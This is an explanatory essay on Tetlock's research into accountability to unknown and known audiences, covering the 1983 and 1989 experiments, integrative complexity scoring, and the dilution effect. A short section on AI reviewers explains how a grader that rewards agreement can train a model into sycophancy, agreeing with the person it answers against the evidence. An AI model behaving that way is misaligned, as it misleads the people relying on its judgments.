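# Accountability to an unknown audience and careful judgment, in people and in AI reviewers

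## What does accountability mean in this research?

In psychological research on judgment, accountability means the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. Since the 1980s, experimenters have studied how this expectation changes the way people think, and much of the work builds on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The experiments are relevant to any job in which people give opinions that others may question, such as auditing accounts, refereeing scientific papers or analysing intelligence. They also raise the question of whether an AI model that reviews other work could have an equivalent expectation.

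Suppose a company choosing a new supplier asks an employee to review the leading bid, and she learns before opening the file that her boss wants the bid to go through. A colleague in another office receives the same file and learns only that someone will ask him for his reasons. Both reviewers are accountable, but she can satisfy her boss by finding the bid good, while he doesn't know what his questioner thinks of it. If he wants the conversation to go well, he needs to think about what that person might object to, such as the price, the references or the delivery date.

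In this research, the *audience* is the person or body to whom one must answer, and it is often a single listener. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, define accountability as the expectation of having to "explain, justify, and defend" one's evaluations, and their first experiment shows how little is needed to create that expectation. Students at the University of North Carolina wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then prepared to grade it themselves. The experimenter told some of them that they would defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, a graduate student in the next office who had a master's degree in logic and English composition and a number of writing and teaching awards. These students put their first names on every page. The others instead wrote a five-digit number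 they chose, and were told that their grades would be mailed confidentially to researchers at another university.

The students knew Becker's name, degree and room, but not whether Becker liked their essays. The term *unknown audience* means only that the judge does not know the audience's views on the matter, even if the judge is certain the audience exists.

The definition excludes some similar situations. Someone who expects only to pass an opinion on to a listener who knows nothing about the subject is not accountable in this sense. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) draws this distinction, since an audience in the full sense may know as much as the speaker or more. It is also not enough that a judgment matters, because a person can care a great deal about a decision that nobody will ever question.

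### What the experiments vary

Accountability can take many forms in an experiment. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about managing intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers describe it as the answers to several questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. An audience may be senior or junior, friendly or adversarial, tolerant of dissent or not. Four differences matter most in the experiments.

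Accountability conditions differ in whether the judge knows the audience's views. Tetlock and two co-authors asked students in 1989 for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to a fellow student in a taped discussion but learned nothing about that student's politics. The rest learned that their partner held consistently liberal or consistently conservative views, and which side the partner took on each issue. The known-audience and unknown-audience conditions differed only in this information.

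Another is timing. *Predecisional accountability* means that the judge learns of the coming conversation before seeing the evidence or taking a position. A later announcement can still change what a person reports, but not how attentively they first took in the evidence. Tetlock varied when the announcement came in a study built around a murder trial. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 essay on the subject, briefly describes the study.

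Whether judges have already taken a position is a separate question from when they learn that they will be accountable. In the 1989 experiment, every accountable student knew about the discussion from the start. Half of them wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their attitudes on a scale that their partner would see. The other half marked the scale first, so they already had a position to defend when they wrote down their thoughts.

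In Beck's interview *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Tetlock calls the kind of accountability he regards as useful "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". He adds that people must respect the audience and must feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

The remaining difference is what the judge must justify. Under *process accountability* people answer for how they judged, and under *outcome accountability* for how the judgment turned out. An intelligence analyst might have to show that she described the reliability of her sources and kept evidence apart from assumption, or she might simply have to be right. Most organisations mix the two. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each. Outcomes lie partly outside an analyst's control, so judging only by results rewards luck. It also invites trickery. When managers at the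 food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year, they shifted shipment dates and paid for services before receiving them. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that process rules become rituals, and that analysts end up working to look rigorous to their superiors.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that experimenters have mostly not told people under process accountability which procedures the evaluator thinks good, while people under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model. Laboratory comparisons of process and outcome accountability are therefore also, in part, comparisons of an unknown standard with a known one. Process accountability could have quite a different effect in an office with a detailed manual of approved procedures, because employees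 would know exactly what to conform to.

### The social contingency model

Tetlock's 1985 essay supplied the theory that ties these differences together, the social contingency model. He objected that psychologists had studied judgment by putting people alone in laboratories and treating them as information processors with nobody to answer to. He proposed that people also be seen as politicians. On this view, in Psych Safety's account, having to answer for one's conduct is a universal feature of social life, and people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

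Tetlock and colleagues also assume that people are "cognitive misers", a phrase they take from earlier psychologists. This means that, other things being equal, people prefer simple rules that let them make up their minds quickly and confidently. The model combines this dislike of effort with the wish for approval to predict a different response in each kind of situation.

A reviewer whose boss wants the bid approved can win his good opinion and avoid extra work by agreeing with him. She would be using what Tetlock calls the *acceptability heuristic*, a shortcut in which people adopt the position they expect their audience to like. The result is conformity, which the literature calls a strategic attitude shift, although "strategic" may suggest more calculation than there is. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift deliberately and sometimes without noticing. He also described "elastic-band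 shifts", in which people return to their old view once the audience has gone.

Her colleague with the unknown questioner would probably take the same shortcut if he could, but he does not know which view to agree with. To win approval, he needs a position that will stand up to whatever the questioner raises, so he has to look for objections himself. This is *preemptive self-criticism*. He thinks harder because he wants to please the questioner and has no easier way to do it, not because he has come to enjoy thinking. An audience whose opinion he does not value should therefore produce no extra thought, which fits Tetlock's remark to Beck about respect.

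Another reviewer recommended the same supplier last month and must now explain that recommendation. Agreeing with a critic would make him look as if he lacked the courage of his convictions, and dwelling on objections would give the critic more to use against him. So he collects reasons why he was right, which is called *defensive bolstering*. He may think as long and as hard as the reviewer with the unknown questioner, but in the model their thinking serves different purposes. His wish for approval explains his behavior better than a dislike of effort does.

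The model has a weakness, which Tetlock and colleagues identified before they ran their 1989 test. People who don't know their audience's views can't simply agree with them, but they can still hedge. A person who dislikes effort could move to the middle of the scale, where no listener will disagree sharply, and stop thinking there. Someone who looked only at the final opinions could mistake this for balance. It is also unclear why people shift toward the views of a known audience. They may shift toward a liberal partner by reflex, as the word "heuristic" implies, or through an honest effort to imagine how the partner sees the matter. A reflex should appear whether or not people have time to set out their thoughts before they answer, whereas perspective-taking should need that time.

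Real situations also mix the conditions. Someone facing an unknown audience can guess at its views, drift toward that guess, and still look for objections. One of the practical arrangements Tetlock thought worth studying was the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation debate a question in a structured way. George described keeping the top leaders' views unknown as one of its crucial ingredients.

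### Measuring how people think

A test of this model needs to measure the thinking separately from the conclusion, and most of the experiments use *integrative complexity* to do this. It is a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of an issue a text recognises (differentiation) and how well it connects them (integration). Integration requires differentiation, because a single consideration has nothing to connect to.

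Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the scale with their own students' writing about capital punishment. One student, whose text scored 1, called the practice barbaric, said that a civilised society does not kill to avenge a crime however evil, and wondered why some people find this hard to understand. Another, whose text scored 3, thought some crimes vile enough to deserve death but worried that imperfect courts would execute an innocent person. This student stated both considerations without relating them. A student whose text scored 5 first explained why people disagree, saying that victims want revenge and criminals want leniency, which circumstances sometimes justify. The student then supported the death penalty, but only where guilt is beyond doubt and the crime especially vicious, using each consideration to limit the other. A 7 would require a grasp of complex trade-offs between values,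 or of how whole ways of looking at the problem relate, and no student's text earned one. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 mark transitions.

The score does not depend on which side a writer takes. The student who scored 1 opposed the death penalty, but a supporter who wrote only about deterring murderers would also have scored 1. Because the score is based on structure, researchers can apply it to almost any verbal material, including speeches, letters and interviews, as the University of British Columbia's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* explains. It describes thinking in a particular situation and time. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of work with the measure, distinguishes it on this basis from conceptual complexity, a trait that stays stable across situations. An experimenter studying how an audience affects someone's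 thinking needs a measure of thinking in a particular situation.

In the 1989 study, two trained people scored the texts. One did not know the hypotheses or which condition each text came from. Their scores correlated at 0.87, and where they differed, the study used the score from the unaware scorer.

The same study used a cruder check, a balance index. Judges sorted each student's thoughts on an issue into liberal, conservative and neutral, then divided the larger of the liberal and conservative counts by the total number of thoughts. An index closer to 1 means more one-sided thinking. A student with four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought gets 4/5, or 0.8. A student with two liberal, two conservative and one neutral thought gets 2/5, or 0.4.

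Neither measure shows whether a judgment is correct. The student who scored 1 may be right about capital punishment. Considering more information can even make a judgment worse if some of it is worthless. Suppose hours of study predict a student's marks fairly well, and someone who knows the hours also learns the student's favourite colour and the name of his dog. If the forecast then moves toward the average, that is the *dilution effect*, the weakening of a sound prediction when irrelevant facts are added to useful ones. To study this effect, Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave some participants only informative facts and others the same sort of facts mixed with uninformative ones, and made some participants accountable.

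### AI reviewers, prompts and graders

An *AI reviewer* is a language model that assesses work by a person or another model and returns a verdict or a score. Developers can influence it through prompts and reinforcement learning. A *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, the work under review and perhaps a remark about who will read the result. It affects the current answer but does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Reinforcement learning does change them. The model writes many reviews, a *grader* (a person, another model or a fixed rule) scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make reviews like the high-scoring ones more probable and those like the low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developers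 hoped it would reward. If a grader gives higher scores to reviews that share its opinion, training favours agreement and may produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is answering, against the evidence. This resembles the acceptability heuristic but arises differently, because the grader scores the review after it is written, and the training works whether or not the model has anything like an expectation that someone will ask it for reasons.

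## What happens when people do not know the views of those they must answer to?

*Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (Tetlock, 1983) reported an early experiment on this question. Kunka describes it in detail in a 1985 doctoral dissertation at Loyola University Chicago, *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*. Students gave their opinions on three current social issues in a short questionnaire. Some expected nothing more to happen. Tetlock told the others that another student would read their answers and that they would then have to explain and justify them face to face. He told one group that this partner was consistently liberal, another that the partner was consistently conservative, and a third nothing about the partner's views. Before filling in the questionnaire, students wrote down their thoughts on each issue, and Tetlock promised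 that the partner would not see these pages. He could then compare what students would say in public with what they had just written in private.

Students who expected a liberal partner gave more liberal answers than students with no partner, and students who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. What they wrote privately changed much less than their public answers, so at least part of the change was in how they presented their views. Students who knew nothing about the partner hardly changed their answers. Their slight shift in the liberal direction was no larger than chance could produce, though Tetlock suspected that they were guessing at a fellow student's likely politics. But their written thoughts were more complex than those of the other three groups, which did not differ reliably from one another.

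Because everyone wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, the experiment could not show how an audience affects people who have already taken one, or whether people need time to think before they conform. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger ran a larger version that varied the order of these two steps.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues recruited 325 students, who took part in small groups. The experimenter told them the study was about how people think about controversial policies, and defined the four that would come up. Affirmative action meant quotas for minority groups in education and jobs. Tuition meant a large rise in costs for students at the University of California, who then paid only fees for services such as sports facilities and health care. The nuclear freeze would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and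 deploying new nuclear weapons. Capital punishment meant the death penalty for especially brutal crimes.

The students with no audience were told that everything they wrote would be confidential, and that even researchers at their own university would not analyse it. The accountable students were told the same about their written thoughts, but knew that they would later have a taped discussion of their opinions with one fellow student, who was their entire audience. No teacher or employer was involved, and nothing depended on how the conversation went.

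The four audiences were the same as in 1983. Students who knew their partner's views could tell which answer the partner would welcome on every issue. The liberal partner supported affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposed tuition and capital punishment, while the conservative partner took the opposite positions.

Half of the students had five minutes to write about each issue and then rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good). The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. Each of the eight resulting conditions had about forty randomly assigned students.

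The table gives the averages. Complexity is scored from 1 to 7. One-sidedness is the balance index, where 1 means that every thought favored the same side. The attitude scale runs from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

| Order | Audience | Complexity | One-sidedness | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 4.68 |
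| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.49 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| Attitudes first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 4.64 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 4.67 |

### When the partner's views are unknown

Among students who wrote first, thoughts averaged 2.05 for complexity when the partner's views were unknown, 1.76 when the partner was conservative, 1.66 when the partner was liberal, and 1.56 when there was no partner. The score with an unknown partner was significantly higher than each of the others, though the difference was least clear for the conservative partner. When the four issues were analyzed separately, the effect was reliable on three. On tuition it was in the same direction but not reliable.

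The half-point gap is small on a scale that goes up to 7, but large compared with how much students differed from one another. It is about 0.87 standard deviations, calculated from the test statistic that Tetlock and colleagues report and assuming that the two groups were the same size. As an illustration, suppose that every text had scored either 1, for seeing one side of the issue, or 3, for recognising at least two. To match the averages, 28 per cent of texts would have recognised a second side when the writer expected no questions, and just over half when the writer expected questions from someone whose views were unknown. Real texts also earned scores in between and above.

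Still, the average score in the best condition was below 3, the score of the student who thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent. For most students in this experiment, preemptive self-criticism probably meant noticing an objection. Few can have worked out how the objection limited their own view, which a 5 requires.

Only one of the two complexity scorers was unaware of the hypotheses and each student's condition, but the study used that scorer's marks wherever the two differed. The complexity averages therefore all reflect blind scoring, though they depend on one person's judgment. The other scorer's marks were close. Both judges of one-sidedness were blind, and their scores point the same way for the unknown partner, averaging 0.75 against 0.82 for no audience.

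A sceptic could also object that the score rewards a cautious style. In an interview with Beck (Government Executive, 2017), Tetlock explained that a president's speeches count as more complex when they are full of qualifiers such as "however" and "although". Someone who expects an argument might add such words without thinking any harder. The students had less reason to do this than a president, because they believed their partner would never read these pages. But they may have been rehearsing concessions for the conversation, which would raise their scores whether or not they took those concessions seriously.

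Nervousness does not explain the result either. On seven-point scales, accountable students reported feeling more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11) and more uncomfortable with the experiment (4.26 against 3.15), though they also liked it more and had more fun. These feelings did not depend on the partner's views or on whether students wrote first, whereas the complexity of their thinking depended on both. Taping is a common way to make people self-conscious, but it does not explain the result, because all the accountable students expected it and most did not think in more complex ways.

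The social contingency model predicts that people think carefully when they do not know their audience's views, but students might instead have moved to the middle of the scale to avoid the effort. The average attitude of students who did not know their partner's views was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of students with no audience and well above the midpoint of 4. This counts against widespread hedging, but averages are a weak test, because they could stay the same if strong liberals and strong conservatives both moved toward the middle. Comparing the spread of opinions in each group would be a better test, but Tetlock and colleagues give only the averages.

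Experimenters cannot check the answers to any of the four questions, so the results show how people thought, not whether they were right. The same laboratory also used tasks with known answers. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) gave participants real people's responses to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and found that accountability reduced overconfidence.

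### When the partner's views are known

The students who wrote first also conformed. Their attitudes averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for students with no partner. They shifted by around half a point even though they had never met the partner and would lose nothing by disagreeing.

Students who rated the policies first did not conform to their audience's views. Their ratings averaged 4.71 with a liberal audience, 4.67 with a conservative one and 4.64 with none, and the differences among the four groups were well within chance. Like the others, these students had known about the partner from the start, but they did not have time to write about each issue before rating it.

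This surprised the experimenters, because a reflex would have pulled students just as far toward the partner when they rated first. The written thoughts are further evidence against a reflex. Students expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 for students with no audience. Students expecting a conservative partner listed 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts. When Tetlock and colleagues statistically held the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts constant, the partner's effect on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that students had imagined how the partner saw the issue and adopted some of that view.

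The evidence against a thoughtless shift is stronger than the evidence for an empathic one. A student who coolly decided to agree with her partner would also need time, and might spend it collecting reasons for the position she was about to announce. The thoughts she wrote down privately would then lean toward the partner too. The statistical adjustment can't distinguish her from a student whose mind really changed, because in both cases the thoughts and the attitude move together. The 1983 result, in which public answers moved much further than private thoughts, fits the calculating student better. It is quite possible that both kinds of student took part.

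People may also be poor judges of how much they conform. Kunka, who used Tetlock's procedure for a different purpose, asked students afterwards how much expecting the discussion had affected their answers. Their ratings were not systematically related to how much their answers differed from those of similar students who expected no discussion.

Surprisingly, thoughts written for the conservative partner were as mixed as those written for an unknown one, with one-sidedness scores of 0.74 and 0.75 respectively. The score for the liberal partner was 0.82, the same as with no audience. Much of this is probably because the students were mostly liberal and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. A liberal student preparing for a conservative partner would balance her list by adding conservative points, of which it would otherwise have few, but she would have nothing to add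 when preparing for a fellow liberal.

So a known audience does not always make thinking more one-sided. An audience that disagrees with the judge can supply the missing objections. Yet complexity was lower with the conservative partner than with the unknown one, at 1.76 against 2.05. A student who has moved partway toward agreeing with a conservative may list points from both sides without weighing them against each other. This reading goes beyond what Tetlock and colleagues tested, and they do not explain the gap between the two measures.

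A mostly liberal campus also affects how students who held firm compare with students who gave way. In the 1983 experiment, students who resisted moving toward their partner had more complex thoughts than students who moved. In 1989 this was true only with the liberal partner, where students who took more conservative positions also wrote more complex thoughts. Liberals who held firm before a conservative wrote thoughts no more complex than those of students who gave way. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the surroundings, not to how liberals and conservatives think. A conservative student arguing with a liberal also disagreed with most of the campus, while a liberal student arguing with a conservative could expect most people nearby to agree with her. The liberal campus probably also made students less willing to move toward the conservative partner, which may be why they shifted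 0.43 points toward the conservative and 0.69 toward the liberal. Both findings might reverse at a conservative college.

People also conform to known views outside political discussions among students. Negotiators find it harder to reach a compromise when they expect to justify the settlement to the people they represent and know that those people want toughness. *Do the Right Thing* placed account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they felt answerable to over the most accurate information.

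### When people have already taken a position

Accountability lowered complexity among students who rated the policies before writing. Those facing the unknown partner scored 1.39, a quarter of a point below the 1.64 scored by students with no audience. In the illustration where every text scores 1 or 3, the share of texts that recognise a second side would fall from 32 per cent to about 20. The same announcement of an unknown partner added half a point among students who had not yet taken a position.

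The liberal partner lowered complexity further, to 1.32. The drop for the conservative partner, to 1.47, is doubtful. Tetlock and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for it, meaning that a difference this large would arise about one time in twenty if the partner had no effect. But their test statistic gives about 0.10 on a two-sided test, so the reported figure is correct only for a one-sided test, which looks for a drop and ignores any rise. A one-sided test is defensible because the model predicted a drop, but the evidence for this partner is weaker than for the other two.

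These students had committed themselves to very little. Some minutes earlier they had marked a few scales, knowing that the partner would see the marks, but they had not argued for their answers or acted on them. A reviewer who has already sent a recommendation to a client has far more to defend.

Having a position made thinking simpler only for students who expected to defend it. With no audience, students who rated first scored 1.64 for complexity and students who wrote first scored 1.56, which is no real difference. Tetlock and colleagues had expected commitment to simplify thinking even when nobody would ask about it. Psychologists had long argued that people feel discomfort when their thoughts clash with a choice they have made, and relieve it by finding reasons for the choice.

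Students with no audience, most of whom held liberal attitudes, listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue when they rated the policies first, compared with 1.75 when they wrote their thoughts first. Across all the audience conditions, the correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal attitudes was also higher for students who rated first (0.74) than for those who wrote first (0.60). So students seem to have gathered some supporting reasons even without an audience. Doing so did not make their thinking less complex, perhaps because they had no critic to prepare for and so no motive to leave out objections.

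Accountability can do more damage when the earlier decision has gone badly. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues cite, participants acting as decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Accountable participants found it harder than unaccountable ones to write off money already spent and to admit a mistake. Although the board's scepticism gave these participants reason to reconsider, they tried to prove the board wrong.

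Personality explained little of how the students responded. The experimenters expected dogmatic people, who tend to think in rigid either-or terms, to be quicker to defend a position and slower to criticise it. More dogmatic students did write simpler thoughts overall, but the audience did not affect them differently. The result for social anxiety is unclear. Tetlock and colleagues write that anxious students facing an unknown partner had more complex thoughts, but the correlation they print is negative, which would mean the opposite. Most of their other personality predictions failed, and with that many tests one or two successes could easily be luck.

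### Other experiments

The half of the 1989 experiment in which students wrote first nearly repeats the 1983 experiment, with a fourth issue added. In both, students' thinking was most complex when they did not know their partner's views, and students who knew those views reported attitudes closer to them. The agreement is encouraging, but the same psychologist ran both studies with the same scoring method. No other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the unknown-audience condition, though one may exist in a thesis or an obscure journal.

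The nearest independent test is Kunka's, finished four years before the larger experiment appeared. He wanted to know whether a popular questionnaire on moral reasoning measured moral maturity or just politics, and he used Tetlock's procedure to see whether an audience could change the answers. His 135 undergraduates, at a Jesuit university, first completed an attitude inventory that classified them as conservative, moderate or liberal. They then wrote private thoughts about moral dilemmas and answered questions about them. Some expected to explain their answers to a conservative university instructor, others to a liberal one, and the rest to nobody.

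Sorting the students beforehand fixed a weakness in the 1983 design, where nobody knew what participants thought before they heard about the partner. A liberal who moves toward a conservative partner might be conforming, or might be retreating to the middle, where any position is easier to defend. These explanations predict different results only when the partner is already on the student's side. In that case, a student who conforms should stay put or become more extreme, while one who moderates should move to the centre.

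Kunka's students moved toward the political centre on average, whether or not the instructor shared their politics. On a scale from 0 to 28, where higher means more conservative, conservatives averaged 18.87 with no audience and 16.07 before a conservative instructor. Liberals averaged 8.53 with no audience and 11.13 before a liberal one. Of the individual shifts, only that of conservatives facing a liberal instructor was statistically reliable, although a test of the whole pattern made chance an unlikely explanation. Some students doubted that any discussion would happen, which may have weakened the effect.

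Kunka argued that moderation could have produced the shifts in the 1983 experiment, since his own data also showed a small shift toward each audience when he ignored students' initial positions. This objection only partly applies to the 1989 results. Students with no audience averaged 4.80, already on the liberal side of the midpoint of 4, and the average rose to 5.49 with a liberal partner. Moderation would have lowered it toward 4. The shift from 4.80 to 4.37 with a conservative partner is ambiguous, because both moderation and agreement with the partner would lower the average.

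People who do not know their audience's views may moderate their own, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments from the 1970s that Kunka reviews, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, and separately R. Glen Hass, told participants that they would meet someone to discuss an issue, without saying which side that person took. Participants moved toward the centre of the scale. The students in Tetlock's two experiments did not. Kunka suggested that they may have considered themselves moderate enough already. Another possibility is that writing down their thoughts first gave them arguments to rely on, so they had less need of a safe position. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A reviewer who writes a lukewarm report for an unknown reader may be moving toward the centre as Cialdini's participants did.

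Kunka found no reliable difference in complexity of thinking between students who expected a known audience and students who expected none, which agrees with the 1983 result. He did not include an unknown audience because he thought the results would be too ambiguous to be useful. His experiment therefore supports the claim that a known audience adds little complexity, but the evidence for the claim about an unknown audience still comes from Tetlock's laboratory.

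## Does the extra thought make judgments more accurate?

The experiments with student discussions measured how people thought, but not how well they judged. Testing whether accountability also improves judgment requires a task on which people make a known mistake. Psychologists call a mistake in a predictable direction a *bias*. During the 1980s, Tetlock tested whether accountability reduced three well-documented biases. He and Richard Boettger then tested a fourth, which he expected accountability to make worse.

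### Three errors that shrank

People who receive evidence piece by piece tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first, which is called the primacy effect. Tetlock tested for it in 1983 with a simulated murder trial. Participants read the evidence against the defendant first, the evidence in the defendant's favour first, or the two kinds mixed. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts, some learned this only afterwards, and the rest never expected to justify them. In the last two groups, people who read the incriminating evidence first thought the defendant more likely to be guilty. The order made no reliable difference to people who knew from the start. Tetlock and Boettger add that accountability improved recall of the evidence.

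The crime was fictional, so nobody could check the verdicts against the truth. But people who read the same evidence should reach about the same estimate of guilt, whatever order they read it in. If two groups disagree only because of the order, at least one of them is wrong. Removing the order effect therefore removes an error, even though nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The accountable readers may still have agreed on the wrong verdict.

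Gilbert and Malone, in *Correspondence Bias*, describe how observers often attribute a person's behavior to their disposition even when logic suggests they shouldn't. For example, listeners may think a debater believes in a policy that her coach assigned her to defend. In 1985 Tetlock gave participants an essay for or against affirmative action, told them either that the writer had chosen the side or that someone else had assigned it, and asked for their impressions of the writer. Participants who didn't have to justify their impressions thought the writer held the essay's view even when the side was assigned. So did participants who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their impressions. Participants who knew beforehand made significantly more allowance for the assignment.

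The readers had all the information they needed on the page. People who expect questions have a reason to dwell on the line about the assignment, because an obvious question is "Wasn't he told to write that?"

Tetlock and Kim used the personality questionnaire, which let them check predictions against real answers. After seeing test-takers' responses to 16 items, participants predicted how the same people had answered another 16 and gave their confidence. Some participants learned before seeing the responses that they would have to justify their predictions. Compared with participants who learned this afterwards and those who were not accountable, they predicted more accurately, their confidence was better calibrated, and their impressions of the test-takers scored higher for integrative complexity. Well-calibrated predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are right about seven times in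 ten. According to Tetlock and Boettger, the higher complexity mediated the gains in both accuracy and calibration, meaning that it statistically accounted for much of the link between accountability and better predictions.

The simplest explanation is that hearing about the questioning early changed how people read the evidence. If accountable people had only reported milder opinions because those are easier to defend, people who heard about the questioning after reading should have done the same, but they judged much as people with no audience did. Reporting milder opinions also would not explain better memory of a murder case. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had finished reading may already have settled on a view that they wanted to defend.

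All three experiments came from Tetlock's own research, and only the personality task had an answer key. In all three, participants went wrong because they neglected information that deserved attention, such as the later half of the evidence or the fact that someone had assigned the essay. Real files also contain a lot of irrelevant information.

### Facts that should not count

An example with invented numbers shows why the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a sound prediction, is a mistake. Suppose a student who studies 31 hours a week has an 80 per cent chance of high grades, and a forecaster then learns that he plays tennis a few times a month. To update the forecast, the forecaster multiplies the odds of high grades by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of tennis players among hard-working students with high grades divided by the share among hard-working students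 without them. If both shares are 30 per cent, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 80 to 20 and the forecast should stay at 80 per cent.

A forecaster who averages the facts gets a different answer. The student's tennis playing is not evidence either way, so she might rate it at 50 per cent. Averaging that with the 80 per cent from his study hours gives 65. If she then learns that he is cheerful and averages in another 50, she gets 60. After four such facts she is at 56, most of the way to 50, although she still remembers his study hours.

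Richard Nisbett and colleagues, who documented the effect in 1981, proposed that people judge someone by how closely he resembles the typical case. A student who studies three hours a week resembles someone with poor grades. If he also keeps plants and plays tennis, the resemblance is weaker, and poor grades seem less likely.

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 Berkeley undergraduates to judge two people. The students predicted Robert's grade point average, on a scale where 3.0 was about average for the university. They also rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 where 6 meant as likely as anyone else. In the simplest version, some students learned only that Robert studied 31 hours a week, and others only that he studied 3. They learned two facts about David, such as that he had violent fantasies and a drinking problem.

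Other students received the same facts plus others. Some read useless facts, such as that Robert's friends think him honest or that his longest relationship had lasted two months. Some read facts that pointed the same way as the originals, such as that the hard-working Robert found his courses extremely interesting. The rest read facts that pointed the opposite way. To choose the useless facts, the experimenters had asked other students to rate a long list, and kept only items that at least 80 per cent thought worthless for the prediction. They also checked that these items stayed useless when people read them together, and that raters did not take them as signs of an average student.

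Before they read anything, half of the students learned that researchers would later interview them on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. The others learned that not even the experimenter could trace their answers. All the students wrote down their thoughts for five minutes before predicting. The experimenters told them that the information might or might not be useful, and that anyone who found nothing useful should give the average.

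The table shows how far predictions lay from that average, in grade points for Robert and scale points for David. Larger numbers mean bolder predictions. Predictions for the hard-working Robert were about as far above the average as those for the idle Robert were below it, so Tetlock and Boettger combined them, and they did the same for David. Each figure is the average of 20 students.

| Facts supplied | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
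|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Useful and irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Useful and contradictory | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Useful and further support | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved everyone's predictions closer to the average, but they moved accountable students' predictions far more. For Robert, the distance from the average fell by 45 per cent among students who answered to nobody and by 82 per cent among accountable students. With the irrelevant facts added, accountable students who knew that Robert studied 31 hours a week predicted a grade about a tenth of a point above average, which is almost what the instructions told them to predict if they knew nothing about him. For David, the distance fell by 38 and 82 per cent.

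Accountable students also gave irrelevant facts almost as much weight as facts that contradicted Robert's study habits. They moved their predictions for him to within 0.11 of the average when the extra facts were irrelevant, and to within 0.08 when they were contradictory. These results went against a possibility Tetlock and Boettger had considered, that accountability makes people more selective, so that they would ignore irrelevant facts like the tennis and take proper account of contradictory ones like the boredom.

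### Did people think differently, or only speak more carefully?

Students who expect an interview might choose forecasts near the middle of any scale because mild forecasts are easy to defend. That would produce the same small numbers in the irrelevant-facts row without any change in thinking. But if accountable students were merely cautious, their forecasts should have been milder than the other students' in every row, including the rows where all the facts supported a bold prediction.

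When given only useful facts, accountable students made slightly bolder predictions than unaccountable ones, though the difference was too small to mean anything. With further support, they were bolder still. The gap for David was one scale point (3.65 against 2.65), which was statistically reliable. A student who wanted only to avoid embarrassment would be unlikely to make a bolder prediction about child abuse.

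The students' written thoughts are consistent with this. When students had little to think about, accountability barely changed the complexity of their thoughts about Robert, which averaged 1.35 with an interview ahead and 1.40 without. When they had irrelevant facts to consider, the averages were 2.10 and 1.50. Accountable students worked hard to find meaning in those facts. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial, and a third thought that a man who plays sport must have plenty of energy for studying.

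The complexity of the students' thoughts explains part of the damage. Among students who received irrelevant facts about Robert, accountability and boldness correlated at -0.36. After Tetlock and Boettger statistically held complexity constant, the correlation was -0.21, which chance could have produced. For David the figures were -0.35 and -0.23. The remaining correlations are not small, so something besides complexity may also have mattered, but with 40 students in each calculation it is hard to say how much. More convincing evidence is that students with more complex thoughts made milder predictions when the extra facts were irrelevant (-0.46 for both Robert and David) but tended to make bolder ones when the facts were informative (0.25 and 0.23). Neither positive correlation is reliable on its own, but the difference between the conditions is.

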